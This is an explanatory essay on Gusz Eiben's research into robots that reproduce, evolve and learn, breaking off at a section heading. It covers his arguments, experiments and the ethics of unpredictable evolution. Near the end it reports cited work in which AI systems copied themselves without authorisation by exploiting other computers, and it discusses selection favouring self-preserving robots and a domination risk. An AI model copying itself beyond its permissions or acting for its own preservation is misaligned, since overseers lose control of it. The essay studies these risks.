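# Gusz Eiben on open-ended robot evolution as a route to intelligence and a source of unpredictability

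## Eiben's argument that evolution and a body can produce intelligence

Gusz Eiben (also Guszti, or Ágoston E. Eiben) is a professor of artificial intelligence at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam who works on robots that reproduce, evolve and learn. He studied mathematics at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, took a doctorate in computer science at Eindhoven in 1991, and has also been a visiting professor at the University of York. He became known for his work in evolutionary computing, which borrows reproduction and selection from biology to solve problems on a computer, and wrote a widely used textbook on it with Jim Smith. In an undated interview with Emil Rijcken, given after 2018, he counted among his contributions a set of experiments in which new solutions had more than two parents. The best number was between two and ten. According to VU Amsterdam's profile of him, his long-term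 goal is to demonstrate that artificial evolution can develop artificial intelligence.

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies them at random and selects the better ones. When the candidates are robots, each has a genotype (its coded specification) and a phenotype (the robot built from that code). The genotype may specify the body (physical form, or morphology), the brain (control software, or controller), or both. *Evolutionary robotics* (Doncieux, Bredeche, Mouret and colleagues, 2015), a review that Eiben co-authored, describes the cycle. It usually starts from random genotypes. The system makes a real or simulated robot from each one, records its behaviour in an environment for a while and computes its fitness, the measured performance that determines how likely it is to reproduce. In the review's example, the genotype codes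 a neural network that steers a small wheeled robot through a maze. The designer writes no rules for turning corners, only the fitness measure, which depends on how far from the exit the robot ends up. The better robots become parents. Crossover combines pieces of their genotypes, mutation changes the result at random, and the children go through the same test.

Such a cycle normally ends when the robots are good enough or the budget runs out. Eiben uses "open-ended evolution" to mean adaptation that continues without a fixed end point or direct human oversight. In *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Eiben (2021) remarks that most applications "(ab)use" evolution as an optimiser, whereas real evolution never stops.

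### From living matter to software to hardware

Eiben set out his programme for physical evolution in *Embodied artificial evolution* (2012), written with Serge Kernbach of the University of Stuttgart and Evert Haasdijk, a colleague at the VU. The paper presents the programme as the next step in a history that began in the nineteenth century, when evolution was a theory that explained life on Earth. In the twentieth century, computers let people run evolutionary processes of their own design, which moved evolution from living matter into software. Eiben and his co-authors expected it to move next from software into physical things.

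Engineers could already evolve the blueprint of an antenna on a computer and then build the winner. The 2012 paper instead proposes a physical process in which reproduction makes new objects, selection removes old ones, and the environment does at least part of the selecting. A robot that evolves only its control software counts as "weakly embodied", since what reproduces is still code. The proposal also allows for bacteria instead of robots. Bacteria have the advantage that they reproduce by themselves, while somebody has to work out how a machine can be born. *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, a 2015 review by Eiben and Smith for *Nature*, likewise described evolution in hardware as a new phase of the field.

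The 2012 paper names six "grand challenges", which Eiben restated in 2021 as prerequisites for any such system:

1. Body types. There must be a range of physical designs that the system can produce and reproduce.
2. How to start. The system needs a way of making physical offspring that inherit traits. In 2012 robots could assemble copies of themselves from a stock of ready-made modules, but nobody knew how to make motors, gears or microelectronics replicate.
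3. How to stop. Human supervisors need a switch that ends the process.
4. Evolvability and rate of evolution. The population must make good progress in real time. For medical nano-robots inside a patient that means hours; for explorers on Mars, months would do.
5. Process control. People, algorithms or both must be able to steer evolution while it runs, and to freeze it once the objects have the required properties.
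6. Body-mind coevolution and lifetime learning. Random recombination can give a child a brain that does not fit its body, so every newborn needs a period of learning. Eiben and his colleagues later built this period into their three-stage robot life cycle, the Triangle of Life.

Most of these are hard engineering problems, and the fourth is also a problem for the theory. Eiben and colleagues admit that evolution is a slow form of adaptation, and that too low a speed could rule out the whole approach for some applications.

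### The argument from natural evolution

Why expect intelligence from such a system in the first place? Geluk (2017), in *Robotbaby trapt de industriële evolutie af*, an interview for the Dutch magazine of Speakers Academy, quotes Eiben's answer in two short propositions: evolution can produce intelligence, and artificial evolution can produce artificial intelligence. With the intermediate steps written out, the argument runs:

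1. Natural evolution produced intelligence.
2. It did so through selection, reproduction with variation, and heredity, and these principles do not depend on the carbon chemistry of living things.
3. Engineers can implement the same principles in software and in machines.
4. Therefore artificial evolution can produce artificial intelligence.

Nobody in this debate disputes the first premise. The argument depends mostly on the second, which Eiben defends in *Real-World Robot Evolution*. He considers the worry that biologists only partly understand the mechanisms of natural evolution, and replies that the achievements of evolutionary computing show that implementing the principles is enough. Over more than forty years, evolutionary algorithms have found strong solutions to problems with noisy measurements, no analytical model and many misleading local optima. The 2012 paper cites a satellite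 boom on which evolution outdid human experts. Such successes in optimisation show that the principles work in a new medium, but they are much weaker evidence that the simplified form engineers use is sufficient for intelligence. Eiben grants that the inference from nature "may sound as wishful thinking" and rests his case on the technical record instead.

Software satisfies the third premise, but for a long time hardware did not. In *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, a 2023 book chapter, Nitschke and Eiben wrote that as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve.

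Eiben has not always stated the conclusion equally firmly. In the 2017 interview he called the first proposition a fact and the second a plausible working hypothesis that turns out to be correct. Yet he also told Geluk that he could not say whether robot babies would ever become highly intelligent, and that they might get no further than a squirrel or a dog. The only robot baby at the time, born in his laboratory in 2016, could not recharge its own battery. These remarks are consistent only if "artificial intelligence" is defined broadly enough to include evolutionary computing, which Eiben counts as a form of AI. In that sense, any evolved program that solves a hard problem confirms the hypothesis. If the term means general intelligence like that of animals and people, nothing had confirmed the hypothesis in 2017.

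Five years later, Open Access Government's *Robot evolution* (2022), a commercial profile of the VU group without a named author, makes a smaller claim more cautiously. It argues that natural evolution has filled practically every niche on Earth, so artificial evolution can plausibly produce specialised robots for various environments and tasks. It calls even this a working hypothesis and adds that a proof needs much more research. The difference isn't evidence of a change of mind, since a robot can suit a cave without being intelligent in general, but it is odd that the easier claim has the more cautious wording. On an undated page, *Robotic evolution*, VU Amsterdam calls evolved intelligence "certain" and says that artificial intelligence can "similarly" develop through artificial evolution. The page uses the word "similarly" where the argument needs premises 2 and 3.

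### Possible, but how soon?

Even if evolution and a body can produce intelligence, the process could take a billion years and so be of no practical use. Eiben raises this objection himself in *Real-World Robot Evolution*, where he asks whether an evolving robot population would produce results in weeks, years or millennia. He answers that the idea will not work unless evolution becomes very sample efficient, which means reaching good performance without building and testing many robots.

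Eiben's rough calculation shows how much manufacturing time limits the evolution of robot bodies. He assumes that a robot takes 12 hours to manufacture, a new controller takes 10 seconds to install, and a test takes one minute. Producing and testing a thousand new robots at a single facility would then take about 501 days, while testing a thousand new controllers in one existing body would take less than a day. Eiben would therefore move as much of the search as possible from bodies to brains by letting each robot learn, and would screen genotypes before building robots from them. These measures surely help, but he doesn't estimate whether they help enough to produce intelligence, as opposed to a good way of walking.

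In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined the claim that evolutionary algorithms on fast computers could repeat in software what natural selection did and produce human-level intelligence. They put the number of neurons in all animals alive at one time at roughly 10^25, and estimated that simulating a billion years of such nervous systems within one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 floating-point operations per second, depending largely on how detailed the model of a neuron has to be. The most powerful supercomputer of the day managed 10^16. At the pace they cite, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a century of progress would multiply that by about 10^15, which only just reaches the bottom of the range.

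Engineers can evolve intelligence more efficiently than nature did, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence and much of it acted on other things, such as the race between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this waste could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they cannot tell whether by 5, 10 or 25. Eiben's physical robots need no simulated world, since the real one supplies the physics, but they cannot live faster than real time. The largest reductions come from selecting directly for intelligence, which happens only in part in a population that mainly adapts to its surroundings.

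Shulman and Bostrom also point out that the fact that evolution produced intelligence does not show that it does so fairly easily. If intelligent life arose on only one planet in 10^1000, its inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them, so our own existence is poor evidence about the odds. Abilities that evolved independently on several branches of the tree of life are better evidence, because our existence does not guarantee them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many specific ways in which intelligence might be hard to evolve, and should raise confidence that human-level AI is feasible. On some views about how to reason from one's own existence, however, the data remain compatible with extreme difficulty. Eiben's argument is safer if he needs only the intelligence of his squirrel, which is a less demanding target than the human level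 they discuss.

Eiben's argument still supports the claim that evolution is one route to intelligence. As Shulman and Bostrom note, this does not imply that evolution is the only route, or the easiest. Eiben needs a separate argument about bodies to recommend robots over any other kind of machine.

### Why a body

Eiben told Rijcken that every form of intelligence we know has a body, which he takes to indicate that intelligence needs a body as well as a brain. His argument also rests on a more specific claim, that behaviour always depends on the body, the brain and the environment together. For example, people who walk well on solid ground will sink in deep water if they keep walking. Their legs have not changed, but they now need to swim. Embodied intelligence is intelligent behaviour that arises from all three acting together.

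Doncieux and colleagues give an engineering example. A robot hand with twenty independent movements is hard to control, but a gripper made from an elastic bag of grains and a vacuum pump is easy. The bag moulds itself around the object and the pump stiffens it, so the controller has almost nothing to do. A designer who fixes the body before writing the software may miss such solutions, but an evolutionary algorithm that varies both at once could find them.

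Eiben and two co-workers tried to measure how much the body and the brain each contribute. They generated 25 bodies and 25 brains in a system where any brain could drive any body, and tested all 625 combinations in simulation. If fitness hardly varies when one body receives 25 different brains, the brain matters little for that body. Fitness always varied less with the body fixed than with the brain fixed, so the body was more decisive in this system. Eiben cautions that the answer can depend on the robot design and the environment. It must also depend on the sample, since 25 very different bodies combined with 25 rather similar brains would give the same result. The experiment measured fitness, although in the interview the term shifts to "intelligence".

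The general premise that intelligence needs a body has a weakness: it rests on a single sample, life on Earth. Later in the same conversation, Eiben himself says that scientists should not draw conclusions from one sample, and he uses this to argue for artificial life. The animals that support the premise all evolved, and anything that evolves in the physical world has a body, whether or not intelligence requires one.

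He also bases his argument on adaptability. In VU Amsterdam's *Are the robots taking over?*, an undated page, he calls the nature of genuine intelligence a philosophical question, and he considers the human capacity to learn and adapt to an environment essential to intelligence. He contrasts "learning machines" with "machine learning". In machine learning, as he uses the term, people feed an algorithm data they have prepared, whereas a learning machine generates the data it learns from by acting. Learning is harder for an evolving robot than for a human infant, because the infant has much the same body as its parents, while a robot child may have more legs, fewer wheels or a camera on the other side. The learning method therefore has to work for a body that isn't known in advance.

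The two terms exaggerate a real difference. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, is a standard branch of machine learning, and Eiben's group uses it. A program that learns chess by playing against itself also generates its own data, and it has no body. Eiben's robots are special more because they learn with an unknown body in the physical world than because they learn by doing.

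### The objection from AI without a body

Meanwhile, AI without a body has become very capable. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) that its new models had solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer can check every step. They had also designed three working electronic devices from scratch and helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such work usually requires highly trained people, but these models have no body and did not evolve in Eiben's sense. If "intelligence needs a body" is a claim about what a system can do, these results count heavily against it.

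Eiben answered an earlier version of the objection in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* in August 2024. According to the university's English summary, VU Amsterdam's *Guszti Eiben in Volkskrant* (2024), he wants AI "which is actually intelligent", and contrasts this with the view common at companies like OpenAI that AI is a super brain that has reached its goal once its answers seem smart enough. By this reasoning, answers alone are not enough, however good, because genuine intelligence also requires adaptation to an environment and, as he adds on the undated VU page, self-awareness.

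If adapting a body to its surroundings is part of what "intelligent" means, as the reply implies, then intelligence needs a body by definition, and no experiment with robots or chatbots bears on the question. Eiben's own machines also fail this standard, since he says on the same page that robots lack self-awareness. The standard is also hard to reconcile with his views on morality and life. When Rijcken asked him whether robots could be moral, he proposed to judge them by their actions, regardless of the mechanism that drives them, and he wants the criteria for life to concern function more than material. If intelligence were judged the same way, the theorem-proving model would count as intelligent.

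Eiben concedes that digital AI makes up the vast majority of the AI in daily life, and VU Amsterdam adds that his evolutionary method is not effective for designing care and home robots. The objection does not apply to the narrower thesis that intelligent behaviour includes acting as well as thinking, as the 2022 profile puts it, and that acting well in the physical world takes a body and a brain that fit each other. But this thesis does not require evolution. Engineers can also put a language model into a robot they designed themselves. Eiben says in the 2024 interview that this approach is not what he is after, but Anthropic reports that its new models have made substantial progress on robotics evaluations. Evolution would be the better way to an intelligent robot only if it produced bodies and brains that designers using such models do not find.

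## What robot evolution has achieved, 2013 to 2026

Experiments can test whether evolution finds such bodies and brains. Most experiments by Eiben's group follow a plan that Eiben, Bredeche and colleagues set out in *The Triangle of Life* (2013). The plan is for robots that reproduce and evolve in the physical world, which a Robohub post about the paper, also titled *The Triangle of Life*, calls "ferociously hard". The triangle's sides are three periods in a robot's life: construction, infancy and maturity.

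### Why a newborn robot must learn

Construction begins when the genotypes of two parents combine, and ends when the child's body exists. Eiben considers it the most technically difficult of the three periods. During infancy only the brain changes, as the robot practises skills that depend on its body, such as walking, avoiding obstacles and gripping. Engineers can install other abilities, such as image processing, in every robot beforehand. Infancy ends with an examination, and the score becomes the robot's fitness. A robot that fails leaves the system, while one that passes becomes an adult, which works, tries to survive and may become a parent.

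Robots that score well enough to mate have brains that fit their bodies, but crossover and mutation can break up that fit in their children. If one parent walks on four legs and the other crawls like a snake, their child may inherit the legs and a controller that sends waves along a spine. The child would do badly if tested immediately, and evolution would discard a body that might have been excellent with a suitable brain. Even a brain that fits is only one of the many controllers that could drive the body, so searching among the others will probably find a better one. In *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Eiben accepts any method for this search, including a second evolutionary algorithm that breeds brains for a single robot while the main algorithm breeds robots.

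### From a robot baby to a robot factory

In 2016 Eiben's laboratory took two physical robots through the cycle and produced a third. Jelisavcic, de Carlo and colleagues describe the experiment in *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (2017) as a proof of concept in which they simplified every step as far as they could. The parents shared an arena where they could meet and mate, whereas in the usual set-up a central program tests each robot alone and decides which ones reproduce.

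The robot baby showed that two machines can pass a body plan to a third, but with only one offspring, the project could not show that robots improve this way. Improvement requires selection among several candidates over several generations. Eiben describes the project as a demonstration of reproduction, and of evolution only "implicitly".

Other groups had already selected among physical bodies, using different shortcuts. *Real-World Robot Evolution* describes swimming robots with evolved vertebrae. The researchers built each new generation by hand, which took days to weeks. In Cambridge, a robotic arm stacked and glued cubes into simple walking bodies, sometimes without human help. Each genotype was a list of building steps, and an external computer controlled the finished robots.

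The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which received two million euros in 2018, set out to automate the manufacture of more capable robots. Its partners were the VU, the University of York, the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Edinburgh Napier University, and the robots were intended to clean up nuclear power plants. Since no 3D printer can make good motors or circuit boards, the project's Robot Fabricator in Bristol prints some parts and takes others from an "organ bank" of ready-made components. Robot arms then assemble the parts.

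This work revealed constraints that had not appeared in simulations. A physically possible body may still have an overhang that the printer cannot make or a joint that the assembly arm cannot reach. Eiben therefore proposes testing each genotype for manufacturability before building the robot. He adds a viability test, which rejects robots that lack, for example, a battery or motors. These filters save material but narrow the search, because rejecting a body also removes every design that might have descended from it. Eiben leaves open how much this affects the designs that evolution can reach.

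He also wants to evolve a simulated population alongside the physical one. Both would use the same genetic code, so a simulated robot and a real one could produce a child, which engineers could build in simulation or in hardware. Simulation would supply many candidates without the work of building them, and the physical robots would supply genes that have worked in reality.

### What a new body costs

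Eiben relies so much on learning because, by his estimate, producing 1,000 new robots would take 501 days, while 1,000 new controllers would take less than a day. Building each robot takes 12 hours, so construction accounts for 12,000 of the roughly 12,017 hours, and faster tests would save almost no time. A new controller takes only 70 seconds, including a one-minute test, so about 600 can be produced and tested in the time it takes to build one new body.

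Bodies can therefore adapt only slowly in open-ended evolution. A single facility would need 50 days to replace a population of 100 robots once, and a useful adaptation may take many such replacements. If the surroundings change within days, only learning can adapt the robots in time. More facilities would speed up evolution proportionally, but Eiben accepts only one or a small number for safety reasons. The estimate is also optimistic because it allows only a minute for testing each robot. That is enough to see whether a robot walks, but hardly enough to see whether it can survive in a cave or on another planet, and selection in open-ended evolution depends partly on survival.

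### What learning adds

In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2022), Luo and colleagues used simulation to measure the benefit of infancy. Their robots consisted of up to ten modules (a core, bricks and motorised hinges) and had to move towards targets in three directions on an endless flat plane. Each run started with 100 random robots and added 50 children per generation for 30 generations. In one version, each child took its fitness test with the brain it inherited, while in the other it first tried 100 controllers. The researchers ran each version ten times.

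With learning, the robots needed eight generations to reach a speed that took 21 without it. They also evolved different bodies, although learning changes only the brain. The best robots without learning were all flat and made only of hinges, while the best learners were more varied and more symmetrical, with more bricks and limbs. A body that needs a skilled controller has a chance to perform well if the robot gets time to learn how to use it.

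Comparing by generations favors learning, because each robot that learned used about a hundred times as many tests. Luo and colleagues therefore also compared single runs of 30,000 tests each. Evolution alone completed 199 generations and reached a best fitness of 1.92. With learning, the first 100 robots used all the tests, and the best of them scored 31.90. Those robots had random bodies and no parents, so their advantage came entirely from learning. With 150,000 tests, the best robots were again much better with learning, although the average robot was slightly worse. *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026) confirms that counting tests and counting generations can lead to different conclusions about learning.

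In hardware, the number of robots matters most. One run of the experiment involved 1,550 robots, which a single facility would need about 775 days to build at Eiben's rate. Building the robots for all ten repetitions would take 21 years.

The result most relevant to intelligence is a steady rise over the generations in the average of what Luo and colleagues call the learning delta, a robot's score after learning minus its score with the inherited brain. The average had also risen steadily in an earlier study with a different task, learning method and genetic code. The researchers conclude that evolution produces bodies that are better at learning. There may be a second cause, since selection depends only on the score after infancy and so puts little pressure on the inherited brain to work well at birth. Even so, the fitness function did not reward learning ability directly, only movement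 towards a target.

### Is the body or the brain more important?

Eiben and two co-workers ran an experiment that crossed 25 bodies with 25 brains. It is probably the case study in *Analysing the Relative Importance of Robot Brains and Bodies*, a paper on modular robots whose bodies evolve and whose brains both evolve and learn. An invented example with three bodies and three brains shows how the experiment works. The numbers in the cells are fitness scores.

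| Invented data | Brain 1 | Brain 2 | Brain 3 | Standard deviation with the body fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Body B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Body C | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Standard deviation with the brain fixed | 3 | 3 | 3 | |

A robot with body C scores between 8 and 10 whatever its brain, while a robot with brain 3 can score anywhere from 4 to 10. The body therefore matters more than the brain in this example. Eiben told Rijcken that he found the same pattern in the real table of 625 robots.

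The measure is less informative about how well a body and brain suit each other. Suppose there are three bodies and three brains, and each brain suits exactly one body, so that the three matching pairs score 9 and the other six score 1. Scores in the table then vary equally along rows and columns, so the method correctly rates body and brain as equally important, but it misses that only the combination matters. The Triangle of Life exists because of such mismatches, which do a great deal of damage.

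### How joint evolution loses good bodies

Mertan and Cheney (2025) studied this damage in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*. They first trained a controller for each of the 1,305,840 usable soft robots that fit on a three-by-three grid, using a two-dimensional simulator, to find out how well each body could perform. Then they ran three well-known algorithms that evolve body and brain together, 100 times each, and compared the results with what each body could achieve.

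| Algorithm | How it protects variety | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs that stopped short of a local peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-fitness Pareto optimisation | Shields young lines from older ones | 17 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| MAP-Elites | Keeps the best robot of each body type | 22 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Morphological innovation protection | Eases selection on newly changed bodies | 13 of 100 | 57 of 100 |

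A body counted as near-optimal if its potential lay in the top 30% of the fitness range, which only 308 bodies achieved. An algorithm that stopped short of a local peak missed a better body close by, at times a single changed cell away. The reason was the mismatch that Eiben and colleagues described in 2013. A child with a changed body still had a controller tuned to the old one, so it scored below its potential and the algorithm discarded it. When Mertan and Cheney let an algorithm evolve bodies alone and gave it each body's true potential, it found near-optimal bodies consistently and with less computation. The other algorithms had therefore missed these bodies because they misjudged them, not because the bodies were especially hard to find.

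None of the three algorithms gives every newborn a full period of learning before it competes, so the finding isn't a direct test of the Triangle of Life. If anything, it supports the case for infancy, and Mertan and Cheney discuss training a controller fully for each body as a remedy. But they tested about 6,000 controllers per body to make their map, and even then the ranking among the best bodies had not settled. Early in training, that ranking was no better than chance. On Eiben's figures, 6,000 trials in a physical robot would last 117 hours, almost ten times as long as building it, so an infancy long enough to reveal a body's potential may be slow even though each trial is short.

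How long learning has to last depends on the robot's brain. Mertan and Cheney trained neural networks with 1,417 adjustable numbers. In *Robots Need Some Education*, a thesis that Fuda van Diggelen defended at the VU in March 2025 with Eiben as supervisor, most of the controllers are much simpler. One chapter compares three learning methods on 20 modular bodies whose controllers have 6 to 28 adjustable numbers. All three methods found good ways of walking for every body within 300 trials. One of them depended more on luck than the others and seemed to favour bodies with many joints. In an evolving population, such a bias would give more offspring to bodies that happen to suit the learning method.

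In the thesis, Van Diggelen also found that learning during infancy can harm evolution by drawing it towards simple bodies that learn quickly. Le Goff and Hart (2021) had seen something similar when they combined evolving bodies with a weak and then a strong learning method. The weak method preserved more variety, but with both methods the population settled too early on mediocre bodies.

Joint evolution also has an advantage. It gave Mertan and Cheney the best controllers for the five best bodies on their map, and they document cases in which training a controller on the finished body alone could not match the result. A controller that evolves through a series of different bodies, much as an animal learns to move while it is still growing, may avoid getting stuck on poor solutions. Eiben needs results like this because they give a reason to evolve body and brain together instead of finding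 a good body first and training it afterwards.

Eiben has meanwhile changed one of his own rules. In 2021 he called it an "essential feature" of the Triangle of Life that infants cannot reproduce, because this protects the population from the genes of unproven robots. Morphological innovation protection instead lets young robots reproduce and protects them from removal. In *Fertility During Learning in Evolutionary Robot Systems*, Di Matteo, Weißl and Eiben (2025) compared both schemes with a new version of the Triangle of Life in which infants can reproduce. The new version produced much fitter robots than either and kept the population more varied, so barring infants from reproducing apparently did more harm than good.

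### The reality gap

Nearly all of these results come from simulation, and robots often perform worse once built, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. Every simulator is slightly inaccurate, and selection favours bodies that score well, even if the simulator's errors raised their scores. *Evaluation of frameworks that combine evolution and learning to design robots*, which Eiben co-wrote with Li, Buchanan and others, notes that designing body and brain together is especially challenging when engineers evolve the robots in simulation and build them later.

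Most of the physical robots in *Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies* (2020) had lower fitness than their simulated versions. This was because hand assembly left small gaps at the joints and made sizes slightly wrong, cables and batteries changed the weight, and the robots slowed down as the battery ran low. An engineer can correct such faults in one known robot, but they accumulate in an evolving population because unrealistic designs have the most offspring. Van Diggelen found that learning makes this worse, since a robot that practises in a faulty simulator gets better at exploiting the faults. De Carlo's *Real Robot Reproduction*, another VU thesis, still describes the differences between simulation and reality as large and very difficult to bridge.

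Training a robot's brain on the physical robot avoids errors from the simulator. Van Diggelen developed a method by which physical modular robots learn several basic ways of moving within 15 minutes, compared with 12 hours for construction. They learn from scratch and without prior knowledge of their bodies. This learning does not correct a body that was selected in simulation because the simulator was wrong about friction.

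### Eiben's forecasts

In July 2021 Eiben expected Robot Fabricators and training facilities to be working together with a test ground, the arena, within five to ten years, or between July 2026 and July 2031. At the time he knew of two working fabricators, in Cambridge and Bristol, but of no training facility where newborn robots learn with feedback from cameras or people. Van Diggelen has since supplied much of what such a facility needs, with the fast learning method and a multi-camera system that tracks the robots. But the thesis still describes fully automatic assembly as something for the future. It also notes that robot evolution can seem far-fetched to engineers, partly because so few experiments use real robots. The state of the field in 2025 makes the later years of Eiben's range more likely than the earlier ones.

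His forecast about robot breeding is harder to check. He told Rijcken that breeding farms could exist within five years, given enough funding, but the interview is undated and almost any delay could be blamed on a lack of funding. In the same interview he said of the nuclear clean-up robots that "we will not make it", which he called typical of such visionary projects, and that another four years of funding would show how to make them work. He said that robots that evolve unsupervised in space were ten or fifteen years away, and that researchers must first work out how such a system can do what people want without causing harm.

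## Why Eiben finds evolving robots hard to predict

A robot colony that evolves unsupervised will reliably do what people want only if they can roughly foresee what it will become. Eiben explains why this is difficult in two papers from 2021. He published *Real-World Robot Evolution* alone in July and *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns* in November with the ecologist Jacintha Ellers and the philosophers Gerben Meynen and Sven Nyholm.

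### Designing the process instead of the robot

Both papers start from what Eiben calls second-order engineering, which means building an evolutionary system that builds the robot. The engineer writes a code that can describe robots with any number of legs, adds a rule for which robots reproduce, and lets the process run, rather than designing a four-legged robot directly.

Eiben told Rijcken that people still define the genetic language of the genotypes, the mutation and crossover operators, the fitness function and the conditions for reproduction. If the robots learn, people also choose the learning method. These choices limit which robots can evolve but don't determine the result. For example, wheeled robots can't evolve if the genetic language has no code for wheels. But a fitness function that measures speed leaves open whether the fastest robots will run, roll or slither.

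The ethics paper describes such technologies as lacking a "steering wheel". Because nobody designs the individual robots, the paper calls for engineers to turn safety concerns into design principles for the evolutionary system.

This loose control is also a reason to use evolution. In *Evolution of Things*, Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) listed surprising solutions among the expected benefits, because engineers can take them apart and learn from them. They also warned of runaway evolution, which they defined as uncontrolled population growth, possibly accompanied by new and unwanted features. When Nitschke and Eiben described the scenario in 2023, they added "potentially dangerous robots".

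### A garden and a planet

In the July paper, Eiben sorts evolving robot systems into four types, according to whether people take part in selection and in reproduction.

| | People help with selection | Selection runs without people |
|---|---|---|
| People help with reproduction | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| Reproduction runs without people | Type 3 | Type 4 |

People may have to help build the robots' offspring until assembly is fully automatic. They can also choose the parents, as farmers have done for thousands of years. Eiben regards both as legitimate shortcuts because selection, reproduction and heredity all remain in place.

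His example of Type 1 is a robot for monitoring a remote rain forest. Nobody knows whether it should have legs, wheels or both, or whether it should be small enough to slip through the vegetation or heavy enough to crush it. Breeders would therefore build a mock-up of the forest, perhaps in a garden, and supervise the evolution of robots there. Once a robot performed well enough, they would stop the evolution, manufacture many copies and send them to the real forest. The copies would not evolve, so people could study the design for as long as they liked before using it.

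For Type 4, Eiben imagines a colony that makes another planet habitable. Its production facility uses stored components or turns the planet's soil and gases into material for a printer. Robots that cannot cope with the planet do not survive, and the survivors have a programmed "basic instinct" to choose mates that do their tasks well. If conditions change, the robots' bodies and brains change over the generations, and the process has no final design that anyone could inspect.

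The colony is worth sending because nobody knows the planet well enough to design robots for it, but forecasting how the colony will evolve requires the same knowledge. The colony can readapt when conditions change, which is useful but can make an initially correct forecast wrong. It can also work where people cannot go, so nobody examines a new kind of robot before it starts work. Eiben told Rijcken that a major question for this kind of AI is how to limit evolution without disabling it, and that he had no answer.

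### Where the surprises come from

Mutation and crossover are random, so two populations with the same ancestors can end up with different robots. On a computer, researchers can repeat a run exactly by reusing the same random numbers, but the physical world adds noise that they cannot replay. A single rare mutation can also survive and spread, and later changes build on it, so the effects of chance need not average out as they do over a thousand dice throws.

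Evolution also produces many failures on the way to its successes. When robots evolve in hardware, those failures are real machines, and according to the ethics paper, producing many arbitrary forms raises the chance of making a harmful one by accident.

Selection adds a different problem because it favours whatever raises fitness, regardless of side effects. That includes behaviour the designers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

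Old traits can also acquire new uses. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) gives the example of feathers, which according to a leading theory first kept dinosaurs warm and only later helped birds to fly. Measuring how well early feathers insulated would have revealed nothing about flight. Similarly, a gripper that evolved to collect soil samples might turn out to be good at pulling batteries from other robots. The ethics paper describes such innovations as highly unpredictable in both direction and size.

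Finally, robots that share a habitat affect each other's fitness. If most of them collect samples in a valley, a robot that can climb may do best, until its descendants crowd the slopes too. Testing one robot alone cannot reveal these effects, and on another planet the surroundings may also be changing.

### The effect of numbers

The chance of producing at least one harmful robot grows with the number of births. In a simple example (not Eiben's), each new design independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one of *n* designs is harmful is then 1 − 0.9999^*n*, which is 9.5% for 1,000 births and 63% for 10,000. At Eiben's 12 hours per robot, a single facility would need almost 14 years for 10,000 births, so the slow pace of hardware evolution provides some protection for now.

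But children resemble their parents, so evolved designs are not independent. Suppose instead that the 10,000 robots belong to 100 families of 100 nearly identical members, and that each family has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The chance of getting any harmful robots falls to about 1%, but if there are any, there are 100 instead of one or two. The expected number of harmful robots is one in both cases.

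Selection tends to remove a harmful trait that lowers a robot's fitness. But if a harmful trait doubles a robot's number of offspring and all its children inherit it, the trait can spread from one robot in a population of 100 to more than half of them in seven generations. With one facility, that would take about a year. The initial chance of a harmful design may therefore matter less than whether it helps robots reproduce.

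### Multiplication, maladaptation and domination

One of the three risks the ethics paper distinguishes is the multiplication risk, that robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials, perhaps including the local air or water. The paper compares this to a plague of locusts, in which each insect does little damage but the swarm can devour a whole region's crops and cause famine.

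Maladaptation means that robots evolve features that help with their task, and so score well on their fitness function, but harm people. They might dismantle houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. In the most extreme cases, they could injure people who get in their way.

The domination risk is that robots become the leading "species" without being directly selected for domination. They might be superior to people intellectually, physically or "emotionally" (meaning that they are stable and consistent). Such robots could be benevolent and still restrict what people do, as a parent limits where a child may go, so people would lose some autonomy even if nobody were hurt.

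According to the paper, animal-level intelligence could be enough for robots to cause significant harm, because they have physical bodies and could cooperate in large numbers, as ants and wasps do. The paper contrasts this with superintelligence, which many people at the time thought implausible or remote. Eiben guessed in 2017 that robot babies might get no further than a squirrel or a dog, but if the paper is right, even robots at that level could be dangerous.

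Biology supports the general point. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports on a 2026 paper about AI systems that can evolve, in which two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher point out that the rabies virus manipulates its mammalian hosts despite being a very simple organism. But a virus finds everything it needs for reproduction inside its host. A robot needs motors and processors that it cannot make, so reproduction is a harder step towards a plague of robots than intelligence is.

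Eiben draws a similar conclusion on VU Amsterdam's undated page *Are the robots taking over?*, which mentions ChatGPT and so is later than the ethics paper. He says that "intelligence alone is not dangerous", since robots do not act out of self-preservation, and names uncontrolled reproduction as the real risk. This fits the ethics paper's multiplication risk better than its domination risk, which can arise from superiority alone. His remark about self-preservation is also doubtful for evolving robots. Those that avoid damage will live longer and have more offspring, so selection would favour self-preserving behaviour even without self-awareness.

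In the July paper, Eiben assumed that runaway evolution inside a computer could do only limited harm, such as filling the memory or causing a crash. That now looks too optimistic. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite work in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution. Still, software doesn't need 12 hours of assembly, as the robots do, so it could multiply far faster.

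### How much supervision helps

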